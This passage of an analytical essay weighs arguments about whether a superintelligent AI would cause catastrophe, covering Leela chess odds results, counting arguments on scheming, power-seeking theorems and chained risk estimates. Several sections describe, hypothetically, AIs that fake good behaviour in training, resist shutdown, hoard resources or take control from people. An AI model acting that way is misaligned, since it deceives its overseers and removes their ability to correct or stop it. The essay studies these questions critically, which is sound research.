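If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have struck the centre of a disc might miss it. Better equipment that made the launch ten times as precise would allow only one or two more bounces. According to Heninger, quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in principle to set the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom without disturbing its speed, so even an arbitrarily intelligent player would face this limit.

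The calculation is a good answer to the assumption that enough intelligence can predict anything. But limits on prediction constrain what an agent can achieve less than they constrain what it can foresee, and Heninger himself describes why. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that score well and return it safely. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic, and they score far more than beginners. A player who could also correct the ball's path after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. Engineers control many unstable systems this way, with quick and frequent corrections.

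An AI's success therefore depends partly on whether it can reach its goals without relying on chaotic processes that it cannot correct along the way. A plan that depended on exactly how a thousand strangers would react over ten years might well fail, however clever the planner, but a plan that could be adjusted every hour would be much harder to defeat. An AI might not get the chance to adjust if people would shut it down after one failed attempt. Neither pinball nor chess, where chance never interferes with a good plan, can show how much of the real world is like pinball's discs and how much is like its ramps.

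### How large a handicap can skill overcome?

Humans would start with great advantages over a new AI. They own the computers it runs on, they control the electricity supply and the armies, and they could refuse to give it access to anything important. Chess is a small-scale test of how far advantages like these can make up for a lack of skill, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some pieces. The queen is the most valuable piece a player can give up, followed by the rook, then the bishop and the knight.

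The most careful test of a version of the chess engine Leela built for odds games took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try hard. Leela moved at blitz speed while playing up to a dozen games at once. It started 31 games without a rook, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), most people had long thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. No human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with an accuracy above 90.

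Leela's handicap games against the world's best players have mostly been much faster. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported one match in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, played 16 games with an extra knight. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. Players from the world's top 50 had won none of their 80 earlier games against the same version.

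The table compares these results with Leela's blitz record at rook odds, also from Leela Chess Zero. The last column gives the rating gap that would produce Leela's share of the points under the Elo formula.

| Leela starts without | Time for the human | Opponents | Games | Leela's share of points | Equivalent Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | world top 50 | 80 | 96% | 552 |
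| a knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 16 | 87.5% | 338 |
| a rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | world top 50 (average rating 2714) | 59 | 75% | 195 |
| a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players (average rating 2166) | 31 | 71% | 155 |

In the last two rows, slower games let players rated about 550 points below the world's elite do roughly as well against Leela as the elite did at blitz. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the extra thinking time is worth about 600 Elo points to humans, and that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. On those estimates, the best grandmasters would still beat Leela at either handicap if they had enough time.

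Other results are similar. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang, playing with an extra knight, lost six and drew four of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of his other four games, and the project concluded that even strong players need longer games to compete. In March 2026, the project offered a prize to any titled player who could beat a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. The organiser expected Leela's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock.

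The engine can lose if its handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in his life, played against Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. After nine games, one of them a stalemate, he beat it. He found that once Leela had few pieces left, it had so few possible moves that he could check he was safe against each one. The post warns that online records probably overstate Leela's strength, since people who win consistently tend to stop playing or choose a harder setting.

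These results weaken the argument that humans would win simply because they start with more. Expert players misjudged how large an advantage is enough to win, even in a game they knew extremely well. But nobody knows whether controlling the power supply is comparable to having one extra knight or many extra pieces, and humans who noticed a threat early might have months to think about it.

The odds bots also had advantages that an AI trying to take control might lack. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that the bots' training included games against networks that imitate human players. By December 2025, they had also played more than a million games online, which they could lose without consequence. The AI might have no such practice and only one attempt. But the rules of chess prevent Leela from adding pieces to the board, whereas an AI could reduce its handicap by earning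 money, copying itself or persuading people to help. Humans also have options that chess players lack, such as switching their opponent off. The chess results make it plausible that an AI could overcome a serious disadvantage, but justifying a figure like 99 per cent would require evidence about the actual advantages on each side.

### What does the agent aim at?

Even if skill decides the outcome and humans have no advantage large enough to offset the AI's, the forecaster still has to know what would count as winning for the AI. Deep Blue's programmers designed it to win chess games. A modern AI acquires its tendencies in training, and its developers may not know what they are. It may not even be an agent in the sense the prediction requires. It could answer difficult questions very well without steering events towards any particular result, or it could pursue different results for different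 users. In either case, it might have no stable goal for the forecaster to predict it will achieve.

A forecaster can sometimes infer an agent's aim from its past behaviour. Someone who did not know the object of chess could watch Deep Blue play fifty games, notice that nearly all of them ended with the opposing king trapped, and expect the next one to end the same way. Arbital recommends this inference when there is a compact description of what an agent's past actions have achieved. It works less well if the agent's circumstances change. An AI that people can correct and switch off may behave well for any of several reasons, and these may lead to different behaviour once people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

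Chess is also a special case because one player's win is always the other's loss. Outside games, an agent can often get what it wants without harming anyone, and it may do better by trading with people than by fighting them. An AI that aimed to prove mathematical theorems might succeed with a modest number of computers and leave everyone alone, or it might want every computer on Earth, and we can't tell which from its ability to achieve its goals.

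Even an AI that defeated all human opposition might not kill anyone, as Yampolskiy's comparison with animals in a zoo illustrates. Vingean reasoning applies equally to a superintelligence that aimed to keep humans alive and in charge. Nobody could predict how it would do so, and a surprising action from it would be good news. The better it was at achieving this aim, the more confident people could be of a good outcome.

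Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 0.99 chance of getting what it aims at, and let q be the probability that its success would be catastrophic for people. Leaving aside the cases in which it fails, and assuming that its chance of success is the same whatever it aims at:

P(catastrophe) = 0.99 × q

The result is about 0.94 if q is 0.95 and about 0.02 if q is 0.02. A far more capable AI might raise the 0.99 to 0.9999, but that would change each result by less than one percentage point. Two forecasters can therefore agree about how capable the AI will be and still disagree widely about how likely humans are to survive.

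The argument from skill therefore answers the objection that nobody can predict anything about a mind smarter than their own. Under the right conditions, it supports the forecast that an AI will achieve its aims. It supports a forecast of catastrophe only with the further premise that achieving those aims would be disastrous for people.

A forecaster may be able to defend that premise without knowing the AI's exact aims. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could work out that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, if some of the same means serve very different aims, people might be able to predict which means an AI would seek, and ask whether they would survive if the AI got them.

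## Predicting harm from an AI whose goals are unknown

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want, but they still predict that everyone would die if it got what it wanted. They rely on two arguments common in writing about AI risk. The first is a *counting argument*, which treats an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. They argue that few of the goals an AI could end up with are good for people, so it will probably end up with a bad one. The second is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If true, this could explain why an AI that didn't care about people would harm them.

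### Eight purple whales

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on their book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Writers could fill books with stories in which this does or doesn't come true, but that wouldn't make the probability about a half. The prediction is so specific that it will fail unless the dominant forces in the world are trying to make it happen. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of the prediction that a superintelligence will produce a good future for people, because an AI could steer in many directions, "most directions aren't good", and current methods give humans very little ability to choose the direction.

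This is a good reply to anyone who estimates probabilities by counting stories. It supports a forecast of catastrophe only if human survival is like the eight purple whales. Survival differs in that "humans are alive and in control" covers an enormous variety of futures and already describes the present. Whales lived in the oceans for millions of years without anyone trying to keep them there. Whalers endangered them in pursuit of oil, with no particular wish to get rid of them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that a superintelligence would be like the whalers, changing the world so much in pursuit of something else that people would survive only if it wanted them to.

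It is also unclear how closely an AI's goals must match what people intended for it to be safe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals are not quite what anyone intended, but nobody needs to fear it. He describes two kinds of error that would be serious enough to fear. The AI might see far too little wrong with taking control away from people, or it might value something else so much that the amount it could realistically get would, in its view, outweigh the harm to them.

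A made-up example illustrates the second kind. Suppose an AI counts the end of human control as a loss of 1,000 points and gains one point for every star it can use. It would leave people in charge if taking control gave it ten stars, but not if taking control gave it a million. Goals that are safe in a weak AI can therefore be catastrophic in a powerful one.

### Scheming and memorisation

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applies a counting argument to training. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. Carlsmith argues that an AI needs fairly specific goals to score well without scheming, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be helpful is a good way to achieve most of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do, so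 other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always memorise their training examples and never learn the underlying pattern. A network that adds two four-digit numbers can receive 100 million different pairs, and there are 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, the training set contained 992 problems. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and give any answers at all to the rest is:

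19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost none of these get even half of the remaining problems right. But networks trained on addition do learn to solve new problems. If the most numerous kind of solution were the most likely, training would almost never produce such a network.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad solutions, so an inability to represent them can't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Many of these bad solutions were close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet in the run the researchers plotted, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples.

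The strict version of Carlsmith's argument fails because we can't tell which kind of network training will produce just from knowing that one kind is more numerous. Similarly, Bertrand's problem has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn.

In comments on a draft, Carlsmith said he finds a "hazy" version of the argument more compelling. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves "substantive weight" unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument predicting memorisation would have sounded just as good and turned out to be wrong.

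However, it would have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone had tested large networks, and to change one's mind after seeing the results. Nobody has comparable results for AI systems much more capable than people. The hazy argument is easier to defend than the strict one because it claims less. "Substantive weight" might mean 10 or 30 per cent, but the argument can't support a figure like 95 per cent.

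Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. They also offer other reasons, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But they discuss these reasons only briefly, and such a low probability requires stronger evidence.

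Belrose and Pope also question whether there is a set of goals to count. Counting goals makes most sense if an AI has a separate "goal slot" whose contents could be changed without affecting its abilities. They think trained AIs are more likely to be collections of habits, which people describe as goals when the description is useful. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for operations and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The system would have failed seriously without plotting against the hospital. Their objection applies less to systems that developers deliberately train to pursue long-term goals.

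### Should the space of goals or the training process set the probabilities?

A count can still be useful if we multiply it by the right weight. Let N_bad be the number of catastrophic goals that training could produce and w_bad the average probability weight that training gives each one, and define N_good and w_good in the same way for all the other goals. Then:

P(bad goal) = (N_bad × w_bad) / (N_bad × w_bad + N_good × w_good)

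In the addition example, far more of the possible networks memorise than learn to add, but training is so unlikely to produce any particular memorising network that it is still more likely to produce one that learns to add.

One popular proposal is that training favours simple solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand bad goals for every good one, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal makes training half as likely to produce it. If the bad goals are each 5 bits shorter than the good one, the odds of getting a bad goal are 1,000 × 2⁵, or 32,000 to 1. If they are each 15 bits longer, the odds are 1,000 / 2¹⁵, which gives a bad goal a probability of about 3 per cent. The good goal needs to be only about ten bits shorter than each bad one to offset their greater number.

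People who accept some weighting of this kind still disagree about what it implies. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simple description leaves more of a network's details free to vary, so more networks fit it. Counting correctly therefore predicts that networks will learn general patterns, but Byrnes thinks it also predicts bad goals. An AI that can plan and deceive can give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so training examples can't distinguish a helpful goal from any other. He agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if there are independent reasons to think that AIs won't scheme in this way.

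Another commenter objects that if almost every way of generalising were bad, deep learning would not work for anything. Image classifiers would fail on new photographs, and chatbots would not follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training. This is a strong objection to the general claim that people don't get what they train for. It is weaker against Byrnes's argument, because an image classifier has no plans to further by giving correct answers.

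The dispute resurfaced on LessWrong in May 2026. One participant argued that friendly minds would be rare under almost any way of sampling possible minds that didn't build in a lot of specific information. The other replied that the probabilities depend on the process that selects a mind, and that nobody knows how hard it is to create one that reliably selects minds that won't kill people. The first participant agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the initial estimate.

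This seems right, so forecasters should base their probabilities on the training process as far as they understand it. The space of possible goals is at most a starting point, and their confidence should reflect how little they know about which of those goals training will produce.

### What evidence about training would change the estimate?

AI systems have already learned goals that their developers didn't intend. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys but also learned to collect keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to chop as fast as possible. When the system was moved somewhere new, it destroyed the forest. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

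Each system mistakenly learned a goal closely related to its task, which counts against the idea that training picks goals at random. But "collect keys" and "chop trees" have no obvious limit, and a very powerful AI could do a lot of damage by pursuing a goal like these, even if it were close to the intended one.

Some failures are easy to correct. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which an AI learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. People should lower their estimates of the risk if equally small corrections keep working as AIs become more capable and face situations unlike any in training. They should raise their estimates if unintended goals persist after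 developers broaden the training, or become more common in more capable systems.

Thorstad expects broader training to help. He argues that the best-known examples involve very simple systems, and that a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to confuse keys with chests. He asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong.

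A model's answer can show that it understood what people would want, but it is weaker evidence of what a more powerful AI would do, because a sincere AI and a schemer would both give that answer. Evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose (with invented figures) that someone thinks there is a 0.30 probability that an AI is a schemer, and that a sincere AI passes a test 99 per cent of the time. If a schemer would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 0.28. If a schemer would pass just 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it to 0.08.

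The most useful tests are therefore those a schemer would find hard to fake. Researchers might put an AI in a situation where it believes nobody is watching, or look for signs of its aims in its internal workings. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents respond to human override, calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Finding such a representation would be more informative than asking the AI, though it would not prove that the AI would resist shutdown.

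### Why options are useful for most goals

Even if an AI's goals have nothing to do with people, it might behave predictably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of π would have reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off, because both would let it calculate more digits.

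Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study agents in simplified worlds with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a value, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

A small case shows how the argument works. An agent has two choices. If it accepts shutdown, the only possible outcome is "off". If it stays on, it can choose between outcomes A, B and C. Suppose that the values of all four outcomes come independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best one is "off" with probability 1/4, and it is A, B or C with probability 3/4. An agent that simply goes for the best outcome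 therefore stays on three times out of four. If staying on leaves k outcomes open and shutting down leaves one:

P(the agent stays on) = k / (k + 1)

With 99 outcomes on one side and one on the other, this is 0.99.

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Take any four different values and assign them to the four outcomes in every possible order. There are 24 ways to do this. The highest value goes to "off" in 6 of them and to another outcome in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use swaps of this kind to make precise the claim that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They also define an agent's power in a state s as:

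POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from s onward, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has power 1/2, and an agent that can always choose freely between two states has power 2/3.

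### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes agents that find the best possible policy, but real training produces agents with imperfect policies. Later work partly addresses this. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also shows that a broad class of decision-makers tends to move towards states with more options if someone could redirect them to a range of different goals.

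A bigger problem is inferring what a particular AI will do from what holds for most reward functions. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. The values he gives these outcomes can be swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have preferred robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, if 18 of 24 rearrangements favour staying on, an AI has a 3/4 chance of staying on only if training is equally likely to produce each of the 24.

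The result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an AI can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and staying on has three outcomes, the simple formula predicts that the AI will enter Dreamland with probability 0.97. If this were right, it would be easy to make AI safe. But an AI might value all 97 states equally, in which case they count as one outcome and the probability falls to 1/4. To do the calculation, we therefore need to know which outcomes the AI would regard as different, and that requires information about its values.

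Turner has become critical of how people use results like his. *The Veto Variable* notes that he has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying theorems on optimal policies to them. Reward adjusts the network during training, but the resulting network need not pursue reward. Turner now calls his own power-seeking papers irrelevant counting arguments, though he still worries about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

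### Do agents with random goals seek power?

Two philosophers have examined how much of Bostrom's thesis holds if an AI's goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He argues that Sia won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help her. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources or improving her own mind would delay the delivery.

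Gallow finds that an AI with random desires is more likely to make some kinds of choice than others, but in many cases only slightly. Such an AI is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

The bias against leaving things to chance shows how weak such an effect can be. Suppose Sia can choose a certain outcome or one of two gambles, each with an equal chance of two other outcomes. The values of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell-shaped distribution. A gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme than single values, so the certain outcome has about a 37 per cent chance of being the best of the three options. Gallow counts this as a bias because it is more than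 one in three, but Sia will still usually choose one of the gambles.

The biases can also conflict. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow noted that an act that leads to more choices may be less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Even the argument for keeping one's desires unchanged is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

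Gallow assumes that learning how much Sia likes one possible world reveals nothing about how much she likes any other. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that wants paperclips will value many worlds similarly. If real goals are structured like this, general-purpose resources might be more widely useful than his model suggests. Gallow asks critics of his distribution which one they would use instead, which is a fair question for anyone who wants to base a forecast on randomly chosen goals.

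In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and makes weaker assumptions about the distribution over goals. He assumes that the distribution favours no outcome over another and rules out no range of goals, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the option with the best average result by its own standards.

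Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a *lottery* is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. "Wider" could mean several things, and he proves a different result for each:

| What the more powerful option offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and some more | More likely than not to choose it |
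| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to improve in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| The same as the first row, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| The same as the second row, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not to choose it |

With some idealisation, this supports Bostrom's claim about survival. A living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so staying alive seems to offer every option that death does and more. Gallow's milk example shows where the idealisation matters, since securing survival, resources or information usually means giving something up. An AI that resists shutdown also permanently loses the option of bringing about a future in which it complied.

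Real choices mostly involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options in them and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, with probability 3/12 against 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, because its chance of being satisfied is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else prefers the second, because its chance is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Neither option is simply more powerful, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

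Tarsney thinks the problem is less serious if an AI has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, whatever it wants. In a simple model of whether an AI would try to gain this power, let 1 be the value of absolute power to the AI, 0 the value of trying and failing, s the value of not trying, and p the chance of success. The AI tries if p is greater than s. If s is 0.1, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough, but if s is 0.9, the AI needs a chance above 90 per cent.

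Instrumental convergence therefore gives better predictions about an AI that could easily take over than about one among many of similar strength. People could also have some influence by making a takeover less likely to succeed or by making cooperation more attractive.

### From seeking resources to destroying humanity

Gallow and Tarsney both study agents with random goals, but neither shows that real AIs will have such goals. Tarsney says explicitly that future AIs might turn out to dislike power, or to have values that would make their power harmless. And even an AI that seeks resources might not seek enough to endanger anyone. Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk often fail to separate three claims, which correspond to the first three rows of this table:

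| Claim | What a forecaster still needs to show |
|---|---|
| More resources would help the AI achieve its goal. | The goal is one that more resources help with. |
| The AI seeks more resources. | It pursues goals at all, the benefits exceed the costs and risks, and nothing else it values stops it. |
| It seeks so much that success would permanently end human control. | It can always use more or fears interference, taking over is better for it than trading or leaving people alone, and it gives too little weight to the harm. |
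| It succeeds. | It has enough skill to overcome human opposition and whatever advantages people start with. |
| Everyone dies. | It has a reason to kill people, or does so as a side effect and doesn't care enough to avoid it. |

Thorstad wants money because it would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want money want to rule the world. A forecaster who predicts that an AI would behave differently has to argue not only that power is useful, but also that the AI would lack the other concerns that restrain most people or that some open-ended goal would outweigh them.

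The theorem about optimal policies doesn't show that an AI that seeks power would harm people. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an AI could want that ability to help people. They only conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible things and won't defer to each other. An AI might also find people useful, and Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering them could remove some of the AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

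Bostrom's example of an AI that calculates the digits of π is the strongest case for pessimism. There is always another digit to calculate, so the AI might never have enough computers. People could interfere with its work, and they use land, energy and materials that could go toward calculation. If it cared about nothing else and could take over at little risk, it would have good reason to do so. The milk-fetching AI can finish its task, and taking over the world would get in the way. To predict which of these a real AI would resemble, a forecaster needs to know whether training tends to produce open-ended goals, and whether an AI with such a goal would also have other values strong enough to restrain it.

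The last step, from loss of control to extinction, depends on how much the AI would care about people once it no longer needed them. Keeping humans alive might use only a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, so an AI that cared about them even slightly might do so. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Are you just pessimistic?* that "AIs won't care about us even a little". This claim is much stronger than saying that training will probably miss the intended goal. The AIs that collected keys and ran past coins also missed their intended goals, but what they learned was still closely related to what their developers wanted. An AI that missed human values by a similar margin would not be indifferent to people. It might care about them in some distorted way, which could still be terrible for them.

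## Combining the ways things could go wrong or right

The argument that an AI's search for resources would end with everyone dead has five steps. Someone who gives each step a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for all five. A person can therefore find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely. But survival may also depend on several steps, in which case optimists face the same problem.

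### When one failure is enough and when it takes several

The essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares two kinds of undertaking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) In a *default-success* undertaking such as commercial aviation, accidents are rare and usually require several separate failures. A plane crash may require bad weather, a misheard message and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. A *default-failure* undertaking goes badly unless several things go right. New software usually crashes the first time its author runs it, and fixing one bug doesn't help if another still makes it crash.

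Suppose that four things matter, and that a forecaster is so unsure about each that she gives it an even chance of going wrong, independently of the others. If catastrophe requires all four to go wrong, its probability is:

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

If safety requires all four to go right, the probability of catastrophe is:

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375

The same doubts push the estimate far below a half in one case and far above it in the other.

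The essay applies this to a common exchange in which Alice says that every plausible future she can think of ends in an AI takeover, and Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technology, so her estimate should be much lower. According to the essay, they disagree about whether AI is a default-success or a default-failure undertaking, not about how uncertain the future is. A security engineer who thinks her company's system is insecure won't be reassured to hear that she doesn't fully understand it, because attackers may find whatever she has missed.

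Uncertainty can be a reason for more pessimism or less, depending on what is uncertain. The essay argues that uncertainty about how the first AI to surpass human scientists will behave is a reason for more pessimism, because a safety plan that relies on specific assumptions about that AI will probably fail. But being unsure whether governments will slow AI down gives more hope than being certain that they won't.

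According to the essay, failure is the default when people try something for the first time and when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built. A misaligned superintelligence could involve both. But most failed first attempts do little harm. A programmer whose code fails, for example, can read the error message and try again. One commenter objected that the main dispute is whether ordinary accidents are a good guide to existential catastrophes, and the writer agreed that the essay shouldn't persuade a sceptic by itself. A forecaster who treats failure as the default for AI has to argue both that something will probably go wrong and that nobody will be able to fix it afterwards.

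### Carlsmith's chain and Soares's conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs six steps to happen, and gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
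| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
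| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith's estimates, now mainly of historical interest, rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can make this much difference. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the 2021 estimate to 12 per cent.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that humanity must meet at least three conditions to avoid ruin. Someone must find a way to deploy AGI that stops others from destroying the world, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations involved must work well enough internally to handle AGI safely. The argument is *disjunctive* because failing to meet any one of these conditions is enough for ruin. Soares therefore thinks that ruin is more than 90 per cent likely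 within our lifetimes, not counting deliberate misuse.

Someone can reach 90 per cent confidence in catastrophe this way without being very pessimistic about any one condition. If each condition has a 46 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all three and surviving is 0.46³, or about 10 per cent. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival would be 51 per cent. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on thinking that the conditions are, on average, slightly less likely than not to be met.

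The two approaches also differ on whether solving one problem would protect the whole world or only the people who solved it. In Carlsmith's chain, there is no catastrophe of this kind if aligned AI turns out not to be much harder to build than misaligned AI. On Soares's view, that would meet only one of the conditions for avoiding catastrophe, because a badly run company or a rival could still deploy the wrong system.

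Both structures can apply at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single AI project causes catastrophe only if four safeguards all fail, and that each fails half the time. The risk from the project is then 0.0625. If twenty projects run this risk independently, the probability that at least one causes catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9375²⁰ = 0.72

Each project is a default-success undertaking, but keeping the world safe from all twenty is a default-failure one.

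### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to the article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent.

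By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two. According to the article, a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to treat the last two stages as if passing the first four would be no evidence of Trump's strength.

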